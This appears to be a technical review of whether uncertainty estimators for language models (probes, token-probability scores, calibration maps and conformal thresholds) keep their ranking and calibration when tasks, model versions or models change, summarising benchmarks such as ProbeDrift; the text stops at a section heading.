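# Do uncertainty estimators transfer across models, tasks and versions?

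## What does an uncertainty estimator measure, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

An uncertainty estimator scores how likely a language model's answer is to be correct. Language models write just as fluently when they are wrong, so the people who run them use these scores to decide which answers to show, which to send to a stronger model and which to hand to a person. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, define the task as learning a function $g(x, y)$ of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Without access to the true answer, the function should predict the grad​e that $y$ would get from an evaluator who has it.

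Researchers usually fit and test an uncertainty estimator on one model and one set of labelled questions, together called the source. In use, the questions may drift, the developer may fine-tune or compress the model, or a different model may replace it, while the estimator often stays the same. The estimator transfers if its scores are still valid on the target, the model or task it is now used on. Scores can be valid in two senses, and an estimator can keep one kind of validity while losing the other.

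### Ranking and calibration

Discrimination is how well an estimator's scores rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change it.

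AUROC needs a clean division into right and wrong. For a summary or a long medical answer, somebody has to pick a cut-off on a quality scale, and Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, object that the choice has been quite arbitrary. The prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR, does without a cut-off. Discard the least confident answers a few at a time, plot the average quality of the remaining answers at each step, and take the area under the curve:

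$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{unc}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{rnd}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{oracle}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{rnd}}}$$

The three areas come from discarding answers in order of the estimator's score, at random, and in order of true quality. A PRR of 1 means the estimator does as well as the true order, 0 means it does no better than random, and a negative value means it does worse than random. Not all papers compute PRR over the same range. *ReDAct* (2026), a study of when an agent should defer from a small model to a large one, stops the curve once half the answers have been discarded, so its values are not directly comparable with those from a full curve.

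Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Their summary measure, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

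$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

ECE depends somewhat on the bins (Guo and colleagues used 15, other papers use 10), and errors in opposite directions inside one bin cancel. An estimator can also have a low ECE and still be of little use. If a model is right 80% of the time, an estimator that gives every answer 0.8 has an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, because it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Real models show a milder version of this problem. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 language models and found that good calibration did not necessarily come with good ranking.

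The Brier score mixes the two properties. It is the mean squared difference between the estimator's score and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the true probability. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to grade the stated confidence of 15 frontier models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than the benchmark's calibrated-random baseline despite reasonable accuracy. An operator cannot tell from a bad Brier score alone which property has failed, and so cannot tell which remedy to use.

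In an extreme case from research mathematics, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compared the success that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra predicted on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis with what it achieved. The model's mean stated probability of resolving a conjecture was 0.617, but it resolved them at a rate of 0.103. The ECE of 0.513 almost equals the difference between those two averages, so the stated probabilities must have been too high in practically every bin. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the roughly 0.09 the model would have scored by assigning 0.103 to every conjecture. However, the model more often than not gave a higher probability to the conjectures it resolved than to the ones it did not, so its ranking carried some information even though the probabilities could not be taken at face value.

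### What each family reads, and what it has fitted

Scores based on token probabilities take the least computation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability. The baseline called maximum sequence probability multiplies these to get the probability of the whole answer, and uses that as the score. Long answers get low scores even when they are good, because the product includes many numbers below 1, so Tao and colleagues take the geometric mean over tokens instead. Length also makes the score harder to interpret, because the probability reflects choices of wording as well as of fact. On two small open models, Vashurin and colleagues measured a PRR of 0.71 for maximum sequence probability on answers of one or two symbols, and 0.26 on answers longer than 210 symbols.

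Stated confidence comes from the model's own text. Either the prompt asks for a number next to the answer, or a second model grades the hedging in the response ("probably", "might"). In the comparison by Tao and colleagues, graded hedging beat the stated number and token probabilities on ranking and calibration. The numbers current systems state are still too high. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence between 90 and 100, its average confidence was about 98, but only about 82% of its answers were right. Across models from six laboratories, 120 of 167 wrong answers in the test with buried evidence had a stated confidence above 80.

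Some estimators measure agreement among several sampled answers to the same question, which requires extra generations. Because one idea can be worded in many ways, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures uncertainty over meanings. Its estimator groups responses that mean the same thing and computes the entropy across the groups. Ten samples that split nine to one between two meanings have an entropy of 0.33, and ten that split evenly have 0.69. Tao and colleagues leave such methods out of their test. One reason they give is that the spread of samples describes uncertainty about the question, while an operator wants to know about the one answer on the screen.

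These scores require no fitting to labelled answers, so after a change the new model just produces new ones. However, anything an operator has added, such as a threshold or a map from scores to probabilities, can become outdated.

A probe has parameters that are fitted to data. Its input is the activations $h$, the internal numbers that the model computes while processing a question and its answer. A linear probe turns these into a probability $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) describes a typical recipe. The model answers about a thousand questions from a benchmark, and each answer is labelled right or wrong, either by matching it to the reference or by asking another language model to judge. The activations are standardised, $w$ and $b$ are fitted on 80% of the examples by minimising cross-entropy, and the probe is tested on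 the rest. The weights $w$ are meaningful only in the coordinates of the activations they were fitted to. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) vary the layer, the kind of feature and the way of pooling over tokens, and find that design choices with little effect on familiar data can have a large effect on other data.

Probes and stated confidence measure different things. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds one direction in activation space that tracks accuracy and another that tracks the model's stated confidence. The two are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, so a model update could plausibly change one without changing the other.

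An external calibrator is a separate model that reads a question and another model's answer and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. It doesn't need access to the answering model's internals, so it can be used with models available only through an API. Liu and colleagues build one by running the question and answer through an open "tool" model and training a predictor on that model's activations, so their estimator is in effect a probe on a model that did not produce the answer. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trains a language model on a record of past answers and whether they were right, then applies it to models outside that record. Both calibrators learn which kinds of answers tend to be wrong for the models whose answers they were trained on.

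Conformal thresholds differ from everything above in that they come with a guarantee. Split conformal prediction, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set it out, goes like this:

1. Choose an error rate $\alpha$, say 0.1, and set aside $n$ labelled examples that the model has not trained on.
2. For each, compute a nonconformity score $s(x, y)$ that is high when the model gives the right answer little probability.
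3. Take as threshold $\hat q$ the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the lowest. With 500 examples that is the 451st.
4. For a new question, output the set of all candidate answers whose score is at most $\hat q$.

The set then contains the right answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and this probability is called its coverage. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains as the condition that reordering the calibration examples and the new one leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If this holds, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 501 ranks, so it is among the lowest 451 with probability 451/501, just over 90%. The argument doesn't require a good model, and even a poor score gives valid sets, though they are too large to be useful.

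The scores must all come from the same model. *Continual Calibration* (2026) uses the negative log-probability of a label as the nonconformity score $s$ and notes that fine-tuning changes this function, so a threshold from the earlier model no longer carries a guarantee.

### Three maps from score to probability

Most raw scores are not calibrated, so practitioners pass them through a map fitted on held-out labelled answers. Refitting that map without changing the estimator is called recalibration. The map's form determines whether it can change the ranking.

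Platt scaling computes $\sigma(az + b)$ from a score $z$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted by logistic regression. With a positive $a$ the curve rises everywhere, the order stays as it was and AUROC does not move. (A negative $a$ would reverse the order, which is what the fit should produce if the scores rank worse than chance.)

Isotonic regression fits the best non-decreasing step function. It never lifts a lower score above a higher one, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) counts it among the maps that preserve the ranking. However, it can create ties, because every score on the same step gets the same output, and *Beyond ECE* (2026) notes that these ties change the measured AUROC. Vashurin and colleagues use centred isotonic regression, a variant that joins the steps with sloping lines and so preserves the order.

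Temperature scaling divides all the model's logits, the raw numbers behind its probabilities, by one constant $T$ before converting them to probabilities. This preserves the ranking of questions by top-answer probability when each has two candidate answers, but may not when there are three or more, because the result also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. For example, a model might give probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 on one question, and 0.60, 0.40 and almost 0 on another. At $T = 2$, the top probability falls to 0.47 on the first question but only to 0.55 on the second, so the second now ranks higher.

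Recalibrating with the full probability vector instead of a single score can make a large difference. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), one group of decisions had a median confidence of 0.999. The fitted Platt curve maps a score of 0.999 to about 0.78, and it must map equal scores to the same value. Temperature scaling spread the central 80% of the group between 0.41 and 0.93 because it could use the rest of the probability vector. That vector is often unavailable. A probe or a stated percentage gives only one number, so only Platt scaling, isotonic regression and similar methods apply.

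Re-ranking of this kind rarely helps much. On image classification, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling consistently improved ECE but left the distance from a perfect ordering largely unchanged. For calibration itself, few methods this simple do better. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE of a 110-layer image network from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. They also state that the data used to fit the map and the data met later must come from the same distribution. Every change discussed below breaks or may break this condition.

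### Three kinds of change

New questions leave the model as it was. How new they are matters, and papers have meant very different things by it. Stacey and colleagues test probes in five settings of what they regard as increasing difficulty:

- training questions from the test dataset itself;
- a mixture of other datasets, some of them for the same task;
- one other dataset for the same task;
- several datasets for a different task;
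- a single dataset for a different task.

In one survey of the literature, no two works evaluated on the same combination of unfamiliar datasets, and 54% of papers tried only one type of shift. A claim that a probe "generalises" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which datasets and types of shift it was tested on.

A new version of the same model keeps the architecture and alters the weights. There are four common routes:

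- Supervised fine-tuning continues training on prompts paired with the desired answers.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added matrices.
- Reinforcement learning has the model generate answers and makes the ones that earn a high reward more probable.
- Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, so it rounds them and usually teaches the model nothing new.

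An old probe normally still runs after any of these changes, because the number and layout of the activations stay the same. Its scores look plausible whether or not they are valid.

A probe trained on one model's activations may not run on another model, because the activation vectors may differ in length. Even if the lengths match, there is no reason to expect the coordinates to correspond. An external calibrator can still produce probabilities for the new model because it takes text as input, but it has not been trained on that model's mistakes.

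For all three kinds of change, transfer is hard to judge from an estimator's score on the target alone. Suppose a frozen probe has an AUROC of 0.75 on the target. That is a poor result if refitting the probe would give 0.90, and the probe is pointless if token probabilities give 0.78 without any fitting. A sound test therefore compares the frozen estimator with one refitted on the target and with one that needs no fitting.

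### A ranking that survives while the probabilities fail

One of the two properties can hold without the other. Suppose an estimator scores 1,000 answers from the old model. It gives 750 of them a score of 0.9, of which 675 are right, and the other 250 a score of 0.5, of which 125 are right. Overall accuracy is 80%, and ECE is 0 because each group's accuracy equals its score.

The high score goes to 84% of the 800 right answers and 37.5% of the 200 wrong ones. Accuracy might then fall to 50% because the questions get harder or an update makes the model lose some knowledge. If the score distributions for right and wrong answers stay the same, a thousand answers will now include 500 right and 500 wrong, and the same percentage of each group as before will have the high score.

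| | Answers scored 0.9 | Share right | Answers scored 0.5 | Share right | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 80% | 750 | 90% | 250 | 50% | 0.73 | 0 |
| Accuracy 50% | 609 | 69% | 391 | 20% | 0.73 | 0.24 |

AUROC cannot change, because it compares right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each. The probabilities, however, are too high by 21 points in one group and 30 in the other, and the Brier score rises from 0.13 to 0.25, slightly worse than giving every answer 0.5. The estimator still tells right answers from wrong ones as well as before, and replacing 0.9 with 0.69 and 0.5 with 0.20 would fully correct its probabilities. A short formula gives these replacements once the new accuracy is known, but measuring that accuracy requires labels.

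The calculation assumes that the score distributions for right and wrong answers each stay the same, but a real change may alter them. If it disrupts the relation between activations and correctness, AUROC also falls, and relabelling the scores cannot restore it.

### Why a fixed threshold is exposed

Most systems that act on uncertainty compare the score with a fixed threshold. Rabanser and Papernot define abstention this way: the model answers if its confidence is at least $\tau$ and otherwise declines. With $\tau$ set at 0.8, the system using the old model accepted 75 wrong answers per thousand questions. After the change, it accepts 187 at the same threshold, despite accepting fewer answers in total. Even a perfect ranking could not have kept the accepted answers as accurate as before, because if half of all answers are right and the system accepts 61% of all answers, at most 82% of the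 accepted ones can be right.

In routing, a cheap model answers first, and questions whose answers get a low score go to a more expensive model. Here the share passed on rises from 25% to 39%, which increases spending on the expensive model by more than half, and the router still misses more of the cheap model's errors than before.

Deciding whether to escalate an answer to a person usually involves weighing losses, using the score as the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 10 and a human check a loss of 2. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 20%. At a score of 0.9, the expected loss from an unchecked answer appears to be 1, so the system skips the check. But answers with that score are now wrong 31% of the time, so the actual expected loss is 3.1 and the system should check everything.

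An operator who instead uses a quota, always reviewing the least confident quarter of the answers, relies only on the ranking. In this example, 80% of the answers sent to reviewers are wrong, up from 50%, so the review is better targeted than before. But a quota doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the unreviewed answers, which has fallen from 90% to 60%.

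## How far does a probe trained on some tasks carry to others?

Even when the model stays the same, probes that beat token probabilities at ranking answers to familiar questions usually lose to them on unfamiliar ones. The fullest evidence comes from ProbeDrift, a test framework for which Stacey and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes, mostly on the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

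### Five distances from home

Each probe in the main comparison was trained on 1,800 answers, so the probes differed only in where those answers came from. To test on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the researchers trained one probe on TriviaQA, one on 200 answers from each of nine other datasets, one on medical questions, one on three summarisation datasets, and one on dialogue summaries. They did the same for three datasets with short answers (two words on average) and three with long ones (about 37 words). The quality labels came from AlignScore, a model that rates how well an answer agrees with a reference.

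The probe that held up best overall was a small neural network that uses the middle layer's activations, averaged over the answer's tokens. The table gives its PRR on Llama-3.1-8B next to that of maximum sequence probability, which involves no training and so has the same value in every row.

| Training data | Short answers: probe | Short answers: sequence probability | Long answers: probe | Long answers: sequence probability |
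|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Mixture of nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the probe leads by 0.06 when the test data match its training data, but trails by 0.11 after the mildest shift and stays behind after every larger one. Its performance doesn't fall steadily, either. Training on medical questions worked less well for these short-answer questions than training on summaries, even though the medical questions belong to the same task. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings change several things at once, including answer length, subject and the variety of the training data. A shared task label is therefore a poor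 guide to how much the test data differ from the training data.

They also tested ten other trained methods. For Llama, only HUQ-SATMD beat sequence probability on short answers under a shift, and only when trained on the mixture, where it scored 0.59. HUQ-SATMD combines sequence probability with a trained measure of how unusual the activations are. It loses that lead when correctness is judged by exact match to the reference, scoring 0.66 against 0.69 for sequence probability. For Gemma, no trained method beat sequence probability's 0.64 under any shift, and the middle-layer probe, at 0.58, didn't beat it even without a shift. Some methods did worse than chance. On Llama, a two-layer transformer reading attention maps fell from 0.63 without a shift to −0.36 when trained on one dataset from a different task.

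On long answers, sequence probability is at chance, so the probe beats it with a PRR of 0.12, but a PRR that low is of little practical use. The best of nine untrained scores reached only 0.10 on Llama's long answers.

Most of these figures come from a single training run. On a smaller group of three datasets, the middle-layer probe had a PRR of 0.30 in one run after training on several datasets of a different task, but averaged 0.22 over five runs. The shifted values in the table may therefore overstate the probe's performance somewhat.

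The activations still carry the information after the shift, since a linear probe fitted on the new dataset does well. What changes is how the activations relate to correctness. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, a heavily simplified linear probe had a rank correlation with answer quality of 0.35 when fitted at home and −0.09 when fitted on another task. (Whether the datasets share some weaker common signal is a separate question.)

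### How much survives depends on the grader

Stacey and colleagues also used GPT-5 to grade the short answers on which they tested the same probe. After training on several datasets from a different task, the probe kept 71% of its in-domain PRR with GPT-5's grades and 56% with AlignScore's. The difference was much larger on SciQ's science questions, where the PRR was 0.63 with GPT-5's grades and 0.35 with AlignScore's.

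The training labels matter too, especially for long answers. These are the results on PubMedQA for Llama:

| Labels used in training | Labels used in testing | Same dataset | Mixture of other datasets | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Judge | Judge | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Judge | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |

When the judge both labels the training data and grades the test answers, probes keep a good part of their performance. But the probe in the last row ranks answers well by the judge's grades and no better than chance by AlignScore's, even on the dataset it was trained for. The two graders evidently rate long answers differently, and a probe reproduces the standard of whichever one labelled its training data.

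The judge's labels are probably more accurate than AlignScore's. *From Signals to Transfer* compared automatic labels with a person's on 100 SciQ answers from another model. A judge (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) agreed with the person on 94% of them, while AlignScore with a cut-off of 0.5 agreed on only 60%. In a smaller check by Stacey and colleagues, one author compared pairs of answers. AlignScore did about as well as the judge on SciQ and somewhat worse on news summaries, though with 50 pairs per dataset the intervals overlap. Some of the apparent collapse therefore probably comes from errors in the labels.

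Some of the loss remains even with the judge in both roles. Short-answer PRR fell from 0.86 when the probe was trained on the same task to 0.55 when it was trained on a different one. The better retention also doesn't show that the probe overtakes sequence probability. Stacey and colleagues repeated that comparison with two word-matching measures and got the same result, but they didn't repeat it with the judge.

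### Choices that look harmless at home

A developer who tunes a probe on held-out questions from its training dataset sees almost no sign of which designs will fail on other tasks. Across six models, last-layer probes had an average PRR of 0.55 on such questions, against 0.59 for middle-layer probes. When the probes were trained on a different task, the averages were 0.05 and 0.20. One small Qwen model was an exception and did best with somewhat later layers. The choice of tokens follows the same pattern. Using only the answer's final token, instead of averaging over all its tokens, lowered PRR by 0.02 on the same dataset but by 0.12 on a different task. For Llama and Gemma, even a randomly chosen token transferred better across tasks than the last one, 0.20 against 0.09.

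More elaborate networks didn't help. Probes with two to five layers scored between 0.21 and 0.25 on different tasks, and quadrupling the training data raised Llama's average only from 0.30 to 0.32. The fitting method mattered surprisingly much. A linear probe fitted in small steps by gradient descent reached 0.26, while one fitted in a single step with a closed-form formula reached 0.05. The closed-form probe may rely more on small regularities peculiar to the training set, which would be the usual explanation, but adding a standard penalty against this raised its score only to 0.11.

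### Backing off to the untrained score

If the probe is better near its training data and sequence probability is better far away, a natural remedy is to switch between them. Stacey and colleagues call their version hybrid back-off. It works as follows:

1. Compute the Mahalanobis distance between the new answer's activations and the training data. This is a distance that counts a deviation as larger in directions where the training data vary little.
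2. Find its rank $r$ when it is added to the $N$ distances of the training examples, and set $R = r/(N+1)$. A value near 0 means the new answer is close to the training data.
3. Give sequence probability the weight $R + 0.5$ if $R \le 0.5$, and the weight 1 otherwise. The probe gets whatever is left.
4. Convert both scores to ranks within the test set, so that they are on one scale, and take the weighted average.

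At $R = 0.2$, sequence probability counts for 70% and the probe for 30%. Beyond the median training distance, the probe has no influence. If new questions come from the same distribution as the training data, $R$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probe's average weight is one eighth.

Even this small contribution is useful. On Llama's short answers, the hybrid had an in-domain PRR of 0.66, better than the probe (0.63) or sequence probability (0.57) alone, and 0.61 after training on the mixture. In the three more distant settings it scored 0.57 because it had reduced to sequence probability. On Gemma it gained 0.03 in-domain and lost 0.03 on the mixture. The hybrid's main benefit under a large shift is therefore avoiding the probe's losses. An older hybrid, HUQ-SATRMD, does roughly the reverse. It relies on sequence probability for familiar inputs and brings in the trained score for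 unfamiliar ones. Its PRR on Llama fell to −0.08 after training on one other dataset for the same task.

Hybrid back-off fails on long answers, where it falls back on a score that is no better than chance. Even on the tasks the probe was trained on, the hybrid's PRR for long answers is 0.20 on Llama and 0.03 on Gemma, against 0.32 for the probe alone on both models. The fourth step also needs a whole batch of answers to rank. An operator who scores answers one at a time would have to rank each against a stored reference set, which may go out of date.

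An alternative is to give the probe the token probabilities as extra inputs. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, did this with two older models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, and six datasets covering factual questions, reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning. They fitted a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to 4,096 activations, then added four or five features based on probability and entropy. AUROC rose in 32 of the 36 transfers they list, for example from 0.67 to 0.78 for a Llama2 probe trained on the reading-comprehension set SQuAD and tested on TriviaQA. The four exceptions all involved Llama2 and the commonsense set SWAG, where the forest gave the new features less weight than some of the activations.

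The same tables show why ranking and calibration need separate tests. ECE got worse in 30 of the 36 transfers. It rose from 0.08 to 0.15 in the move from SQuAD to TriviaQA, so a fixed threshold could do worse despite the improvement in ranking. Calibration can also improve while ranking gets worse. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a Llama2 probe trained on that exam had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.048, while one trained on SWAG had an AUROC of 0.55 and an ECE of 0.016. The SWAG probe's scores must have stayed close to the model's average accuracy on MMLU, regardless of the answer.

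### Which features travel

ProbeDrift varies the distance of the shift most carefully, while *From Signals to Transfer* compares 19 input features, using a linear probe for each and matched prompts and labels. It covers seven datasets in three formats (short answers, yes-or-no verification and multiple choice). In the table, the home AUROCs are averages over five models and the transfer figures are for Qwen-3-8B.

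| Feature | Home | Another dataset, same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Attention to the two preceding tokens | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The lookback ratio measures, for each attention head, how much attention goes to the prompt relative to the answer so far. A probe trained on this ratio transfers well between datasets of the same format, but its performance drops almost to chance when the format changes. This is likely because a multiple-choice prompt and a bare trivia question differ in length and layout, which changes the ratio whether or not the answer is right.

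Internal variance compresses the model's activity into three numbers: how much the layers' activations differ in direction, how widely they spread, and the entropy of the token probabilities. It scores about 0.07 lower than raw activations in the setting the probe was trained on, but 0.11 higher across formats. A linear probe with only three inputs has less capacity to fit the quirks of one dataset. Token probabilities hold up better than attention across formats but still score below averaged activations, so the evidence for compressed features comes largely from internal variance. Gemma-3-12B showed the same broad pattern, but the ranking of individual features changed considerably.

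Compressing a probe's input to a single number can make transfer unreliable. The spread of activations, used alone, had an AUROC of 0.53 on data like its training data and 0.66 across formats, though no feature should do better away from its training data. Fitting a linear probe to one number mostly determines whether high values mean right or wrong, and that direction was unstable across datasets. A probe fitted to entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.42 across formats, which is worse than chance. An untrained entropy score avoids this failure because it always treats high entropy as a sign of doubt.

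Larger probes, with a hidden layer or convolutions, generally performed worse on other datasets. On the dataset they were trained on, they improved results for weak features but did little for strong ones. Stacey and colleagues found that probe depth made almost no difference, so neither study supports using a larger probe to improve robustness.

### From benchmark questions to claims in running text

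Most deployed models write paragraphs, which take more work to label than benchmark answers. *From Signals to Transfer* therefore tested whether a probe trained on benchmark answers could judge single factual claims in longer text. The researchers trained the probes on about 7,000 labelled answers pooled from the seven datasets. They had three models write texts on 500 subjects, including people, books, cities and films. One language model then split each text into separate claims, and a second labelled the claims.

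The table shows mean AUROC over eight subject areas. The middle column shows the best benchmark-trained probe for each model, and the last column shows the best score that needs no training, both chosen with hindsight.

| Model | Benchmark-trained probe on last-layer activations | Best benchmark-trained probe | Best untrained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.577 | 0.687 | 0.684 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.587 | 0.615 | 0.627 |
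| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.551 | 0.664 | 0.662 |

The standard errors are around 0.01, so the last two columns are practically tied. Probes that used internal variance, layer-by-layer token probabilities or a combination of several features kept a real signal when the task, format and subject changed, while probes on last-layer activations kept very little. Training on the right kind of text didn't solve the problem either. A Qwen probe on last-layer activations, fitted to 256 labelled claims from biographies, had an AUROC of 0.78 on other claims from that set but 0.62 across the eight other areas.

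Scores also varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. For Qwen, the best benchmark-trained probe scored 0.80 on films and 0.62 on historical and other events. *From Signals to Transfer* presents such probes as a low-compute starting point, since they need one generation where semantic entropy needed five samples. That is a fair reason to prefer them to sampling, but a weak reason to prefer them to token entropy, which also needs one generation, requires no training, and scored 0.682 on Qwen and 0.662 on Llama.

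Both kinds of score do better here than in ProbeDrift's long-answer tests, though the comparison is rough because the models and labels differ. Judging one claim at a time probably helps, because a whole summary can be partly right.

### Why earlier papers disagreed

Papers published before these two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether probes generalise. In the survey by Stacey and colleagues, 13 papers tested probes on unfamiliar data, often with only one type of shift. Of these, 46% had no strong untrained baseline, and 61% had no comparison with a simple probe on the middle layers. Seven of the 13 reported beating every baseline they tried, but none of the seven had included both of these baselines.

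The distance between the training and test tasks explains much of the disagreement, and newer results fit the same pattern. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, trained classifiers to combine existing scores, such as agreement between samples and stated confidence. The combination beat the best single score in 23 of 28 transfers. They picked that single score on the test data itself, which favors the baseline, so the gain looks real. But every transfer stayed inside one domain, for example from one set of mathematics problems to another. *DUD* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.930 for a probe moved from TriviaQA to the hallucination benchmark HaluEval, and presents this as a sign that the probe's features are independent of the task.

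A second result on HaluEval suggests caution about that reading. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on another hallucination dataset, RAGTruth, and tested them on HaluEval's three parts. On question answering, AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94. For three of the four models this was higher than on RAGTruth itself, so the question answering part is probably easy. On summarisation, AUROC was only 0.64 to 0.70, even though RAGTruth contains summaries. Papers that each reported only one of these two parts would have reached very different conclusions about transfer.

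A probe can fail to carry over even between tasks in the same subject. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a detector for the medical model BioMistral-7B trained on the artificially generated part of PubMedQA scored 0.954 there, the model's highest result for training and testing on the same dataset, but 0.474 on questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Transfer also depends on the model answering the questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) moved correctness probes among three datasets and measured how far their accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the more common label. The Llama probes kept 81% of this margin, while the Gemma and Qwen probes, on average, did worse than always guessing the more common label. A study of only one of these models could therefore have concluded either that probes transfer or that they don't,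 depending on the model.

Untrained baselines are also hard to beat under other kinds of change. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) trained probes on agents using software tools normally, then tested them while the tools' output was under attack. Across three models, the probes did not consistently outperform entropy, token probability or agreement between samples. For Qwen2.5-14B under one type of attack, all the untrained scores ranked errors better than the probes did. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) changed the dataset and the answering model together. Its trained detector had transferred well between models on a single dataset, but when both changed it did no better on average than the new model's own confidence.

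## Do models carry one internal signal of correctness or several?

A probe may fail on a new kind of question for either of two reasons. The model may have a single internal signal of whether its answer is right, which the probe learned mixed with something else that happened to go with right answers in the training data, such as a short question or a familiar format. In that case, training on more varied questions should help the probe isolate the signal. Or the model may have separate signals for separate kinds of question, and the probe learned one that carries little information about the new kind. The developer would then need labelled answers from every kind of question the probe will be used on.

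The question goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). In it, Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier called P(IK), for "probability that I know", to predict from a question whether the model would answer it correctly. When trained only on TriviaQA, the classifier partly generalized to other tasks, but its probabilities there were often poorly calibrated and mostly too low. Training on those tasks as well improved it greatly. Orgad and colleagues studied such probes in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites that paper for the same gap between familiar and unfamiliar data.

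### What each explanation predicts

Reliance on an incidental clue, known as shortcut learning, can make one shared signal look like several. Suppose that in every dataset, the activations for right and wrong answers differ by 1 on average along the same shared coordinate. In each dataset they also differ by 2 along another coordinate, which is specific to that dataset. Every coordinate has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear probe weights each coordinate by its difference, so it relies mostly on the dataset-specific clue. Its AUROC is 0.94 on its own dataset and 0.62 on another, although the shared coordinate alone would score 0.76 on both. Probes from two such datasets have a cosine similarity of 0.2, so their directions look almost unrelated.

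Varied training data should help here. A probe trained on four such datasets relies less on each dataset's clue, and its AUROC on a fifth rises to 0.69, approaching 0.76 with enough datasets. But if the new questions have an entirely separate correctness signal, AUROC stays at 0.5 however many other kinds of question the developer adds.

Stacey and colleagues found in ProbeDrift that a probe refitted on the new questions works, but both explanations predict this, so it doesn't show which is right. Low cosines between probes don't show this either, because two probes for the same property can have quite dissimilar weights. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the weights of 150 probes with the pattern of activations that each probe responds to. That pattern nearly coincided with the difference between the two classes' average activations,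 but its median cosine with the weights was only 0.30 for a Llama model and 0.23 for a Qwen model. The weights also varied with the questions used for training.

A third possibility is that the model has no readable signal for the new task. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. The probes deteriorated rapidly on arithmetic statements that needed more than one operation, and for the hardest tasks the activations of true and false statements were almost indistinguishable. In that case, neither more varied data nor a separate linear probe would help.

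### Factual questions seem to share a signal

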